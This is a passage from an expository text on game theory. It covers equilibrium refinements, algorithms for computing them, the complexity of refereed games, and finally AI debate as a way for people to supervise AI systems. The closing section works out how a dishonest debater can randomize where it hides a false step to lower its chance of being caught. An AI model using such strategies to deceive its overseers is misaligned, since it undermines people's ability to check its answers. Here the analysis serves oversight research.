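where k and j are constants that depend on the game and how the program divides it, and ε bounds the error in the estimated values. More computation reduces the first term but not the second. The theorem also requires the bound ε to hold wherever the program uses the network, whereas testing a network on sample positions measures its error only on those samples.

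A network can also store the strategy, taking a description of an information set and returning a probability for each action. This is still a behavior strategy, so its exploitability is well defined. If the tree is small enough to search completely, one best-reply calculation gives the exact payoff that the strategy guarantees, however the network learned it. On larger trees, researchers can search for strong replies, as the 2016 study did with local best response. Any reply they find gives a lower bound on exploitability, which can expose a bad strategy, but failing to find a strong reply doesn't prove that the strategy is good.

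## Play at positions that optimal opponents never reach

A strategy with zero exploitability can still prescribe bad moves after the opponent makes a mistake. Suppose player 2 can either stop the game, which gives both players 0, or continue. If he continues, player 1 chooses to receive either 1 or 5.

Player 2 should stop, so the value of the game is 0. If he continues by mistake, player 1 should take 5 rather than 1. But taking 1 is also max-min, because both plans guarantee her 0 and no plan guarantees more. In the sequence-form program, her guarantee v must satisfy v ≤ 0 if he stops and v ≤ x(1) + 5x(5) if he continues. The weights x(1) and x(5) add up to 1, so the second bound is at least 1 and never limits v. Every choice of weights is therefore optimal, and a solver may return any of them.

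Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, credit Koller and Pfeffer with discovering this in practice, while solving games with Gala. Koller and Pfeffer warned that a player who is sure of winning $1 might keep playing for that dollar after her opponent makes a mistake that would let her win $10,000 at once.

### Guess-the-Ace

We can repair the blunder game by solving the part of the tree after the mistake as a separate game. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* (2006), give an example where this method fails. A dealer shuffles a deck of 52 cards. Player 1 can end the game at no cost, or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades.

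Player 1 should end the game, so its value is 0. If she makes the offer anyway, player 2 should say "no", which is right 51 times out of 52. But Gambit, a standard software package for game theory, returned a strategy in which player 2 always says "yes". This strategy is still max-min, because he can't lose money whatever he says. Solving the end of the game separately doesn't help, because player 2's two positions share an information set, so neither can be the root of a subgame.

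### Stricter standards

Game theorists have proposed several stricter kinds of equilibrium, called refinements. Most are defined by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes and letting the probability of a mistake shrink to zero. A strategy is fully mixed if it gives every option a positive probability, so that play can reach every position the opponent and chance allow.

A **sequential equilibrium** (David Kreps and Robert Wilson, 1982) is a pair of behavior strategies, with beliefs about which position play has reached in each information set. Given those beliefs, each strategy must be a best reply from every information set onward. The strategies and beliefs together must also be a limit of fully mixed strategies and the beliefs calculated from them. This rules out strategies that fail to benefit from an opponent's past mistakes. In Guess-the-Ace, player 1 hasn't seen the card,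 so her offer reveals nothing about it. Player 2 must therefore believe the ace is on top with probability 1/52, and say "no".

A **normal-form perfect equilibrium** (Selten, 1975) is a limit, as ε falls to zero, of pairs of fully mixed strategies in which every pure strategy that isn't a best reply has probability at most ε. Von Stengel and colleagues note that, with two players, this is equivalent to an equilibrium in which neither player uses a dominated strategy. It can rule out strategies that fail to prepare for future mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen's example is three-card poker with an added option to raise a bet by a dollar. In Gambit's solution, player 1 sometimes merely calls a bet when she holds the ace. Raising would win her the same $2 if player 2 folded, and $3 if he foolishly called. Calling the bet is consistent with sequential equilibrium because a sensible opponent never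 calls the raise, but raising dominates it.

Neither of these standards implies the other. Suppose that in Guess-the-Ace player 1 can give player 2 another $1,000 after hearing his guess, whether or not it is correct. Saying "yes" is then no longer dominated, because she might give him the money only if he says "yes". Sequential equilibrium rules out this possibility, since she would never gain by giving him the money.

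A **quasi-perfect equilibrium** (Eric van Damme, 1984) is a limit of pairs of fully mixed behavior strategies as ε falls to zero. In each pair, a choice has probability at most ε if another choice at the same information set would earn more against the opponent's strategy, assuming the player plays optimally from then on. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium also meets both of the earlier standards.

A **normal-form proper equilibrium** (Roger Myerson, 1978) is a limit of pairs of fully mixed strategies as a parameter ε falls to zero. In each pair, if one pure strategy earns less than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. Larger mistakes are therefore much rarer than smaller ones. Such an equilibrium is also quasi-perfect, except possibly in what it prescribes at positions that a player's own strategy rules out.

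Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, show the difference with "Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning". Bob covers a penny, and Alice wins it if she correctly guesses heads or tails. Before she guesses, Bob may give her another penny as a gift. Gambit's strategy for Alice was to guess at random without a gift and always say "heads" after one. After a gift, this earns her at least 1, which is above the game's value of 1/2, but guessing at random would earn her 1.5 on average.

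Always saying "heads" is quasi-perfect, because Bob's mistakes might happen mostly when the coin is heads up. It is not proper, because properness requires costlier mistakes to be far less likely. If Alice always says "heads" after a gift, giving one costs Bob half a penny more than the value when the coin is tails up, and a penny and a half more when it is heads up. After a gift, the coin is therefore almost certainly tails up, and she should say "tails". Any other bias fails for the same reason, so she has to guess at random.

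| Foolish play | Sequential | Normal-form perfect | Quasi-perfect | Proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking 1 instead of 5 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| "Yes" in Guess-the-Ace | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| "Yes" when a second gift is possible | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Calling with the ace | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Always "heads" after Bob's gift | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |

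Selten's other standard, extensive-form perfect equilibrium, doesn't fit into this order. It assumes that mistakes happen at individual information sets, so a player also has to allow for her own future mistakes. Etessami describes a two-player game, due to Jean-François Mertens, in which no extensive-form perfect equilibrium is normal-form perfect. So no standard that implies both can guarantee an equilibrium in every game.

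### Adding a tiny probability to every sequence

To compute a quasi-perfect equilibrium, Miltersen and Sørensen change the linear program to require that every sequence of k choices have a realization weight of at least εᵏ, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small positive number.

In the blunder game, player 2 must now continue with probability at least ε. He does so as rarely as he can, which gives player 1

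ε[x(1) + 5x(5)].

Moving weight from 1 to 5 now increases her guarantee, so the program has only one solution, x(1) = ε and x(5) = 1 − ε. As ε goes to zero, the probability that she takes 5 goes to 1.

The order of the last steps matters when a player's own strategy avoids a position. In *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Ganzfried (2026) gives an example where player 1 can choose Out for a payoff of 1, or choose In and then either G for 1 or B for 0. The sequence (In, B) must have weight at least ε², so her expected payoff is at most 1 − ε². One solution of the perturbed program gives weight ε to In and weight ε − ε² to (In, G).

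Both weights go to 0 as ε does, so dividing one limit by the other gives 0/0. If we divide first, the probability of G after In is 1 − ε, which goes to 1. The algorithm must therefore convert weights into behavior probabilities before taking ε to 0. It then finds sensible play even at positions about which the ordinary program gives no information.

### Why the computation stays polynomial

The perturbed game is still zero-sum, so a linear program of about the same size still solves it. The simplex method can treat ε as a symbol throughout. An expression such as ε − 1000ε² takes the sign of its lowest-power term, so it counts as positive, because ε is larger than 1000ε² when ε is small enough. This works well in practice, but the simplex method can take exponentially many steps.

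To guarantee polynomial running time, Miltersen and Sørensen replace ε with a specific number. A solution at a corner of the feasible region is optimal if certain polynomials in ε are all nonnegative. After clearing fractions, their coefficients are integers with absolute value at most some bound K. If ε is at most 1/(2K), the lowest-power term determines each polynomial's sign, so the constraints that define an optimal corner at this ε also define one at every smaller positive ε. The algorithm solves an ordinary linear program once, records which constraints define the optimal corner, solves for that corner again with ε as a symbol, and takes the limit as ε goes to zero.

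K can be exponentially large, but it has only polynomially many digits. For a program with 100 equations and coefficients up to 100, Miltersen and Sørensen's formula sets ε to roughly 10⁻⁶⁰⁴. They call this version "quite impractical" and recommend the symbolic simplex method for real games.

### From normal-form perfect to proper equilibria

In 2002, von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman had already found a way to compute normal-form perfect equilibria. Their method starts from any pair of strategies and follows a path to an equilibrium. Along the path, each player puts weight z on the starting strategy and weight 1 − z on best replies to the opponent's current mixture. The path ends when z reaches 0, though z may rise along the way. In their worked example, z falls from 1 to 9/16, rises to 60/77 and then falls to 0.

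Fully mixed starting strategies act as the players' mistakes. On the last segment of the path, the final strategies are best replies to fully mixed strategies that converge to them, which makes the equilibrium normal-form perfect. The method also works for games that aren't zero-sum. It usually takes about as many steps as the simplex method on a comparable zero-sum game, but in the worst case it can take exponentially many.

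In 2006, Miltersen and Sørensen gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding an equilibrium that is both sequential and normal-form perfect in a zero-sum game. They later published the quasi-perfect version in full. In a small test on three-card poker with a raise, which has a game tree of 91 positions, their symbolic program found a sequential equilibrium in 6 seconds with exact arithmetic, while Gambit's procedure took 75 seconds with rounded numbers.

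The algorithm for proper equilibria solves a series of linear programs instead of perturbing one. It finds player 1's max-min strategies and identifies player 2's mistakes, which are choices that could make player 2 lose more than the value of the game. It then keeps only the player 1 strategies that maximize player 2's smallest loss from these mistakes. It looks for further mistakes and repeats the process, for at most as many rounds as player 2 has choices.

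In one of their examples, player 1 moves up or down, and player 2 then loses nothing unless he makes a mistake, which loses him 1 after "up" and 2 after "down". If she moves up with probability x, his expected losses from the two mistakes are x and 2(1 − x). The smaller of these is largest at x = 2/3, so she moves up two thirds of the time. She randomizes even though the game has perfect information, because if she always moved down, he could concentrate on avoiding the mistake after "down".

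In *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (February 2026) gave another polynomial-time algorithm for the zero-sum case. They also proved that in non-zero-sum game trees with perfect recall, finding a proper equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. In *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, Hou, Cao and Dang (February 2026) described these equilibria in terms of the sequence form.

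### The November 2026 algorithm

Ganzfried's algorithm, from November 2026, computes an exact extensive-form proper equilibrium of a zero-sum game in polynomial time. This equilibrium concept applies Myerson's idea separately at each information set. If one choice earns less than another while all other behavior stays fixed, including the player's own later behavior, the worse choice has at most ε times the probability of the better one. In the game with Out and In, player 1 must choose Out, because after In she might pick B by mistake. Normal-form properness also allows In followed by G.

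The key step restricts the probabilities a player can use at each information set. With three choices, the algorithm divides 1, ε and ε² by their sum to get three probabilities. The player can assign these to her choices in any order, or use any average of such assignments. When she maximizes her payoff within these limits, each choice gets at most ε times the probability of any better one.

Ten choices can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, far too many to list at every information set. Ganzfried instead adds a 10 × 10 table of unknowns whose rows and columns must each add up to the realization weight of the sequence leading to the information set. Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proved that such tables describe exactly the weighted averages of the orderings, so the program needs only 100 extra unknowns at each information set instead of millions. Because the tables scale with the weight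 of the earlier sequence, a player can change an earlier probability without changing what she does later, as the definition requires.

In its last stage, which resembles Miltersen and Sørensen's, the algorithm finds a solution that keeps its form for every smaller ε and takes limits of ratios of weights. Ganzfried credits ChatGPT with a substantial role in developing the theorem and its proof. An efficient implementation remains future work.

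### Whether an optimal strategy needs repair

One can object that refinements are unnecessary, because a max-min strategy already guarantees the value of the game against every opponent and no refinement guarantees more. The foolish moves in the blunder game and Guess-the-Ace come only after the opponent has made a mistake, and the player who makes them still gets at least the value in expectation. The refinements also select different strategies, because each assumes a different pattern of mistakes.

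But real opponents make mistakes, and a player should profit from them. Refinements choose among max-min strategies, so a player can take 5 instead of 1 without lowering the guaranteed payoff. The only drawback is the extra computing time. Zhang and colleagues cite several experimental papers in which refined equilibria produced better strategies in practice. These are strong reasons to exclude plainly wasteful play, even though the value of the game alone doesn't justify excluding it.

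The choice among the stricter standards is less clear and should depend on who is playing. If Bob does tend to give his gift when the coin is heads up, always saying "heads" beats the proper strategy. A computer program may not need to guard against its own future mistakes, so it can safely choose either move in the game with Out and In. Farina and Sandholm designed one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium for such cases in 2021. It assumes that only the opponent makes mistakes.

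Refinements also can't exploit every weakness in an opponent's play. In heads-or-tails with the coin covered, the only max-min strategy is to guess each side with equal probability, so every refinement selects it, even against an opponent who favors heads. The guesser can profit from that habit only by giving up some of his guaranteed payoff.

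## Why refereed games can be decided in exponential time

In a refereed game, two players argue opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and a computer program called the referee decides who wins. The players have unlimited computing power, but the referee must run in polynomial time. The game tree can be exponentially larger than the referee's program, so an algorithm that solves the game in time polynomial in the size of the tree takes exponential time in the length of the input. This puts refereed games in EXP.

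### The rules

Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit the model to Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, defines it in game-theoretic terms:

- The players and the referee all receive the same input x. Player 1 claims that the answer for x is "yes", and player 2 claims that it is "no".
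- The players exchange messages only with the referee. Neither sees what passes between the referee and the other player, unless the referee passes it on.
- The referee may toss coins and keep the results hidden.
- Within a number of steps polynomial in the length of x, the referee either accepts, and player 1 wins, or rejects, and player 2 wins.

If player 1 gets 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the value of the game is the probability of acceptance when both players play optimally.

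For example, suppose x describes two networks with numbered points, and player 1 claims that they differ in more than their numbering. The referee secretly picks one of the networks at random, renumbers its points at random, shows player 1 the result and asks which network it came from. It does this twice and accepts if both answers are right. Player 2 has nothing to do in this game. If the claim is true, player 1 can always answer correctly, so the value is 1. If it is false, the renumbered network is equally likely to have come from either, and she is right both times with probability 1/4. The referee can run this test without a fast way to compare networks, as long as it keeps its random choices hidden from player 1.

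Two rules define when a referee settles a question correctly. Under the exact rule, the game's value must be at least 1/2 when the answer is "yes" and below 1/2 when it is "no". Under the gap rule, the value must be at least 2/3 for "yes" and at most 1/3 for "no". The referee in the network example satisfies both rules.

The exact rule is less useful in practice, because nobody can tell a value of 1/2 from one of 1/2 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ by watching people play. With a gap, repetition makes the result reliable. If the game is played five times with fresh coins and the majority decides, a player who can win each game with probability 2/3 wins overall with probability at least 192/243, or about 0.79. The size of the gap therefore matters little, and *Toward a General Theory of Quantum Games* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2008) uses 3/4 instead of 2/3.

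Feigenbaum stresses that the players must be able to use mixed strategies. With pure strategies, neither player can guarantee a win in a game like heads-or-tails with the coin covered, so a referee who ran such a game would get no answer.

Kol and Raz suggest using this model to check the work of cloud computing services. A customer could give the same long computation to two competing services and identify the right answer as long as one of them is honest. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) uses two competing provers to help a learner choose the better of two models whose inner workings it can't see.

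### From the referee's program to a linear program

Fix an input x, and let T be the largest number of steps the referee can take on x. We can turn the game into a tree as follows.

Each of the referee's coin tosses becomes a chance move in the game tree, with two branches of probability 1/2. Each bit that a player sends becomes a move by that player. If the players answer at the same time, player 1's answer can come first in the tree, hidden from player 2. The rest of the referee's computation adds no branches, because the coin tosses and messages determine it. Each leaf has payoff 1 if the referee accepts and 0 if it rejects.

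A player's record lists, in order, every message she has exchanged with the referee. Two positions are in the same information set exactly when she has the same record at both. In the network example, if the networks differ only in their numbering, the same renumbered network can come from either. Player 1's information set then contains positions where the referee picked the first network and positions where it picked the second.

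The referee can withhold information from a player, but it can't erase what she already has. Her record includes her own moves in order, so she has made the same choices on the way to any two positions in the same information set, as perfect recall requires.

Tossing a coin or reading a bit takes the referee at least one step, so no path has more than T branchings, and the tree has at most 2ᵀ leaves and fewer than 2ᵀ⁺¹ positions. An algorithm can write out the tree by running the referee's program, for at most T steps each time, on every combination of coin results and messages. It then sorts the positions by the players' records.

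The players' unlimited computing power only lets them use any strategy in the game tree, however hard it is to compute. The value of the tree is therefore the value of the game, and the algorithm can find it without simulating the players.

**Linear program.** The sequence-form program has a number of unknowns and constraints proportional to the size of the tree. Its coefficients are short, because the payoffs are 0 or 1 and the chance probability of a leaf is 1/2 raised to the number of coin tosses on its path. If solving the program takes at most Nᵏ steps for a tree with N positions and some fixed k, the total is at most

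(2ᵀ⁺¹)ᵏ = 2^(k(T + 1)).

T is polynomial in the length of x, so k(T + 1) is too, and the running time is within EXP.

The solution gives the game's value as an exact fraction, so the algorithm can compare it with 1/2 however close the two are. Under the gap rule, an estimate of the value with an error below 1/6 is enough.

Gutoski points out in *Entropy, Convex Optimization, and Competitive Quantum Interactions* that Koller and Megiddo's 1992 algorithm already suffices for this proof. The later sequence-form program simplifies the last step but doesn't change the complexity class.

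The bound also holds relative to any oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers every question of a certain kind in one step. If the referee can call an oracle, the algorithm needs the same oracle to simulate the referee. The other steps don't change, because the linear program contains only the finished tree.

A similar proof works for quantum messages, even though a tree can't represent such a game. *Quantum Strategies and Local Operations* (2010) writes out the matrices that describe the referee's actions, which takes exponential time, and then computes the value in time polynomial in their size. Gutoski and Watrous compute the value with a semidefinite program, which generalizes a linear program by allowing the unknowns to be matrices. Quantum and ordinary refereed games can therefore be used to decide the same class of questions.

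### Why the payoff matrix is too large

Suppose the referee tosses ten coins, shows the results to player 1 and asks her for one bit. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records when she answers. A pure strategy chooses a bit for each record, so she has 2¹⁰²⁴ pure strategies, a number with 309 digits. But she has only 2,049 sequences, two for each record plus the empty one.

| Coins shown | Possible records | Pure strategies | Sequences |
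|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 17 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 65 |
| 10 | 1,024 | a 309-digit number | 2,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a 315,653-digit number | 2,097,153 |

With r coins she has 2^(2ʳ) pure strategies and 2ʳ⁺¹ + 1 sequences. The size of the payoff matrix is therefore doubly exponential in r, and so is the time needed to write it out. The reduced normal form is just as large, because every record can occur.

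We can get a better bound than doubly exponential time without solving a linear program. If the answer is "yes", player 1's optimal realization weights prove it. The list of weights is exponentially long, and a checker can compute player 2's best reply to it in exponential time, so the question is in NEXP. Player 2's optimal weights prove a "no" in the same way, so the question is also in coNEXP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have such proofs. Solving the linear program improves on both bounds because it finds the weights in exponential time.

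### What the players see and remember

The class of problems that referees can settle depends on what the players know. Most of the results in the following table come from Feigenbaum's survey. "One round" means the referee sends each player one question and gets one answer from each.

| Players | Exact rule | Gap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both see everything | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Both remember, some information is hidden, one round | EXP | PSPACE |
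| Both remember, some information is hidden, polynomially many rounds | EXP | EXP |
| Player 1 forgets, player 2 remembers | NEXP | NEXP |
| Player 2 forgets, player 1 remembers | coNEXP | coNEXP |

If the referee shows both players every message and coin toss as it happens, the game has perfect information. Backward induction then needs only polynomial memory, as it does for other perfect-information games given by their rules, so the decision problem is in PSPACE. This argument doesn't apply to games with hidden information, because backward induction fails there.

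Refereed games can also decide every problem in PSPACE in this way. In a standard example, the players set the variables of a logical formula in a fixed order. Player 1 tries to make the formula true, and player 2 tries to make it false. Deciding which player can force a win is PSPACE-complete, but the referee only has to check whether the formula is true once all the variables are set.

Feigenbaum describes this result as extremely robust. The class is still PSPACE if player 2 makes random moves, with either acceptance rule. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, proved that the referee doesn't have to read the whole debate. If the players encode their arguments suitably, the referee can toss a number of coins proportional to log n, where n is the input length, and read only a constant number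 of bits. They also note that the players don't need to randomize in these games, because a player with perfect information always has an optimal pure strategy.

*A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) gives the results for forgetful players. If player 1 forgets, the sequence-form program no longer describes her strategies correctly, but a "yes" answer still has an exponentially long proof. She never has to mix more pure strategies than the tree has leaves, so the proof can list at most 2ᵀ pure strategies and their probabilities. Player 2 still has perfect recall, so a checker can find his best reply in time polynomial in the size of the tree and the list. This puts the question in NEXP.

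Under the exact rule, such referees can decide every problem in NEXP. The proof uses the same formula game as the NP-hardness proof for trees. A short program can describe a 3-SAT formula with exponentially many clauses, and deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is NEXP-complete. To play the game on this formula, player 2 sends the number of a clause, which takes only polynomially many bits, and the referee works out the clause for player 1. As before, she names a variable and forgets the clause before setting the variable. If she makes the clause true, the referee tosses a coin and accepts on heads. Otherwise it rejects.

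The value is exactly 1/2 if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise player 2 can keep it below 1/2 by picking a clause at random. But with exponentially many clauses, the value may be only slightly below 1/2, so this game doesn't satisfy the gap rule. A referee can create a gap by treating the forgetful player as two teammates in separate rooms and comparing their answers to related questions. Protocols with two such teammates can decide every problem in NEXP.

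If player 2 is the one who forgets, "yes" and "no" trade places and the class becomes coNEXP.

### Why exponential time is necessary

The upper bound cannot be lowered to polynomial time, because referees can settle every question in EXP, and EXP is larger than P. Feigenbaum and colleagues proved this for the exact rule but left the gap rule open. In *Making Games Short* (1997), Feige and Joe Kilian showed that the gap rule also gives EXP with polynomially many rounds, but only PSPACE with one round.

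Feige and Kilian proved their lower bound for EXP using arithmetization, according to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*. This technique rewrites the steps of a computation as polynomials, so that a referee can test a long computation at random points. An arbitrary oracle doesn't come with a suitable polynomial, so this proof doesn't carry over to every oracle, whereas the proof of the upper bound does.

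Kol and Raz's protocols help explain why extra rounds matter. A computation can be represented as a logical circuit with s gates in d layers. With r rounds, the players and the referee exchange about d^(1/r) bits, multiplied by a power of log s. If d is 2²⁰, d^(1/r) is 1,048,576 with one round, 1,024 with two and 4 with ten.

An exponential-time computation may need a circuit with exponentially many gates, s, and exponentially many layers, d. The logarithm of s is still polynomial in the length of the input, and if the number of rounds, r, is polynomial, d^(1/r) can be small too. With one round, d^(1/r) is just d, so d has to be polynomial. Circuits with exponentially many gates but only polynomially many layers correspond to PSPACE if a short program can describe them.

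Gutoski describes how Feige and Kilian decide a one-round game using polynomial memory. Their algorithm starts with any strategy for player 2 and builds a list of strategies for each player. At each step, it adds to player 1's list the most random strategy, as measured by entropy, that beats everything on player 2's list. It then adds to player 2's list a strategy that beats everything on player 1's list. When one player has no such strategy, the other wins.

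This procedure stops reasonably soon because the entropy of player 1's strategies keeps falling. Each new strategy beats an opponent that the previous one lost to, so by the gap rule the two differ substantially. Their average beats all the opponents that the previous strategy had to beat, and its entropy is higher than the average of their two entropies. But the previous strategy already had the highest entropy of any strategy that beats those opponents, so the new one must have noticeably less.

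The argument depends on the game having only one round, because player 1's strategy and the referee's program then determine the probability of each question and answer. In a longer game, the referee's later questions to her can depend on what player 2 said earlier, so her strategy and the program no longer determine these probabilities.

*Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) lists as an open question what happens between these extremes, in games with any fixed number of turns from three up. It counts the referee's questions and the players' answers as separate turns, so one round is two turns.

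### Matrix games described by short circuits

The acceptance rule matters even more in a game where the referee asks no questions. Each player sends one message, and a small logical circuit computes the payoff from the two messages. Computing the exact value of such a game, called a succinct zero-sum game, is EXP-hard, but approximating it is easier.

*On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* proves the hardness result by turning the evaluation of a circuit into a game. The circuit has m wires. Each wire carries either a fixed input or the AND or OR of two earlier wires. Player 1 claims that the output is 1. She makes a statement about one wire, such as "wire w is 1", while player 2 chooses a test:

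- For an input wire, she loses 1 if she states the wrong value.
- For the output wire, she loses 1 if she says that it is 0.
- If w is u AND v, there is one test for u and another for v. In the test for u, she loses 1 for saying "w is 1" and gains 1 for saying "u is 1".
- If w is u OR v, she loses 1 for saying "w is 1" and gains 1 for saying "u is 1" or "v is 1".
- For any two wires, she loses 1 for talking about the first and gains 1 for talking about the second.

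All other payoffs are 0. The last kind of test makes her talk about all wires equally often. If the output is 1, she can pick a wire at random and state its true value, and she averages at least 0 on every test. If the output is 0, no mixture of statements averages at least 0 on every test, so the value of the game is negative.

For example, suppose the inputs are a = 1 and b = 0. The value is 0 if the output is a OR b, and −1/11 if it is a AND b.

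The difference shrinks as the circuit grows. Even if the output is 0, player 1 can state the true value of a random wire and fail only the output test. This lowers her average payoff by 1/m, so the value is between −1/m and 0. An exponential-time computation can correspond to a circuit with exponentially many wires, so the exact value can depend on an exponentially small difference.

This also explains the table's entry for one round and the exact rule. A referee can collect the statement and the test, then accept with probability 1, 1/2 or 0 when the payoff is 1, 0 or −1, respectively. Under optimal play, the referee accepts with probability at least 1/2 exactly when the circuit outputs 1.

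An approximation can ignore such small differences, and it can also use short strategies. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, show that each player has a near-optimal strategy that chooses uniformly from a short list of pure strategies. If payoffs are 0 or 1 and each player has at most n pure strategies, a list longer than

ln n / (2ε²)

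is enough for an error of ε. With 2¹⁰⁰ pure strategies and an error of 0.1, this comes to 3,466 entries.

If we draw k pure strategies at random from an optimal mixed strategy, the chance that their average payoff against any one reply is more than ε below the expected payoff is at most e^(−2kε²). The opponent has at most n pure replies, so the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most n·e^(−2kε²). This is below 1 when k > ln(n)/(2ε²), so some list of k strategies has an average payoff no more than ε below the expected payoff against every reply.

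A referee can use such lists to tell whether a game's value is well above or well below a threshold u. Each player sends a list, and the referee averages the payoffs over all pairs of entries and compares the average with u. The player who is right has a list that wins against every list the other could send. The class S₂ᵖ consists of the questions that a referee can settle this way, with one short message from each player and no coin tosses. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* proves that this approximation problem is complete for the version of S₂ᵖ in which the input is guaranteed to have such a gap.

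An algorithm can also find near-optimal strategies by repeated play, using a method by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. It starts with all of one player's pure strategies equally likely. After each round, it lowers each strategy's probability according to how much that strategy would have lost against the opponent's reply. With n pure strategies, the average strategies after R rounds are within 3√(ln n / R) of optimal, so an error of 0.1 with 2¹⁰⁰ pure strategies takes about 62,400 rounds. The algorithm can't write down 2¹⁰⁰ probabilities, but the opponent's earlier replies determine all of them, and a solver for NP problems can use those replies to draw a pure strategy with the right probability.

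Approximating the value to within a fixed percentage of itself is probably harder, because the allowed error shrinks with the value. Polynomial memory is still enough, but the problem isn't in S₂ᵖ unless a widely expected separation between complexity classes fails.

Short lists don't make refereed games equally easy when a player has to answer questions. A pure strategy is then a table with an answer for every record, and there may be exponentially many records, so the referee wouldn't have time to read even one strategy.

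## What optimal debater strategies look like

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two systems to argue in front of a human judge. Both systems see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which system gave the more useful true information. Each system maximizes its own chance of winning, so the debate is a two-person zero-sum game in which the judge acts as the referee. After training, the systems can answer questions without debating.

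In one example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both debaters play optimally, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between two Go professionals helps an amateur tell which is stronger.

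### When every statement is visible

In the basic version, both debaters see every statement. Backward induction can then solve the argument, so neither debater needs to randomize.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many primes there are below some number. In a small version, a debater claims there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are 6. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Suppose it says 4 in the lower half, which is true, and 3 in the upper half, which contains only 11 and 13. Its opponent challenges the figure for the upper half. The first debater must now divide its 3 primes between 9–12 and 13–16, which each contain one prime, so at least one of the new figures is wrong too. After four challenges, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

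The opponent's optimal strategy is to always point to a half with a wrong count. This works even if the first debater knows the strategy in advance. A debater that starts with the true count can win by keeping every later count true.

The judge has very little to read in debates like this. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a protocol in which one debater writes down the output of every gate in a logical circuit, and the other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location of that gate and three more bits. For a circuit with about a million gates, that comes to 23 bits, although the first debater has to write out about a million. Letting the judge choose at random what to read hardly helps, because the judge must still read at least about log₂ n − 3 bits if the answer depends on all n bits of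 the input.

Optimal play needs no randomness here, but Irving and colleagues still refer to Nash equilibria. They explain in a footnote that some versions of debate have simultaneous turns, and that a debater's limited capacity can make a game with perfect information behave like one with imperfect information.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyze debates in which only the opening answers are simultaneous. For each pair of answers, the argument that follows is a game with perfect information, so backward induction gives its value. These values form a payoff matrix for the choice of answers. Debaters may therefore need to randomize over their answers, but not over their arguments.

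A debater model with limited capacity may process two different transcripts the same way. It then has to give the same reply to both, as if they belonged to one information set. If the transcripts differ in what the debater itself said earlier, the debater also lacks perfect recall, and the sequence-form program no longer applies.

### A distribution for every record

If the judge can exchange private messages with each debater and hide coin tosses, an optimal strategy gives a debater a probability distribution over its next message for each possible record of the messages it has received and sent.

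As in other refereed games, the record gives the debater perfect recall, so it can make a fresh random draw for each message.

The distribution may depend on any part of the record, not just the latest question. If the judge asks for the same fact twice and rejects inconsistent answers, a debater that chose its first answer at random has to repeat it. A debater that looked only at the latest question could not reliably do this, like the player who forgets her first bit.

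The indifference condition implies that, at any record that play can reach, all the messages an optimal debater uses do equally well against an optimal opponent.

A table of these distributions needs an entry for every possible record, and there are more than 10³⁰ records once the judge has sent 100 bits. The sequence-form program still computes the table in exponential time. Mixing only a few complete plans wouldn't make the table shorter, because each plan also needs an entry for every record.

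A debater may also have many optimal tables. If it can word the same claim in two ways and the judge treats both alike, it can split the claim's probability between the two wordings in any proportion. More generally, any average of two optimal lists of realization weights is also optimal.

### Hiding a false step

A small example shows where the probabilities come from. A dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with a two-step argument, in which exactly one step must be false. A critic knows that the conclusion is false but not which step is false. The critic picks one step for the judge to test. The test always catches a false step 1 but catches a false step 2 only half the time.

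| | Critic tests step 1 | Critic tests step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Step 1 is false** | 1 | 0 |
| **Step 2 is false** | 0 | 1/2 |

Let x be the probability that the debater puts the falsehood in step 2. Testing step 1 catches it with probability 1 − x, and testing step 2 catches it with probability x/2. The debater wants the larger of these to be as small as possible, which happens when they are equal. This gives x = 2/3, where both probabilities are 1/3.

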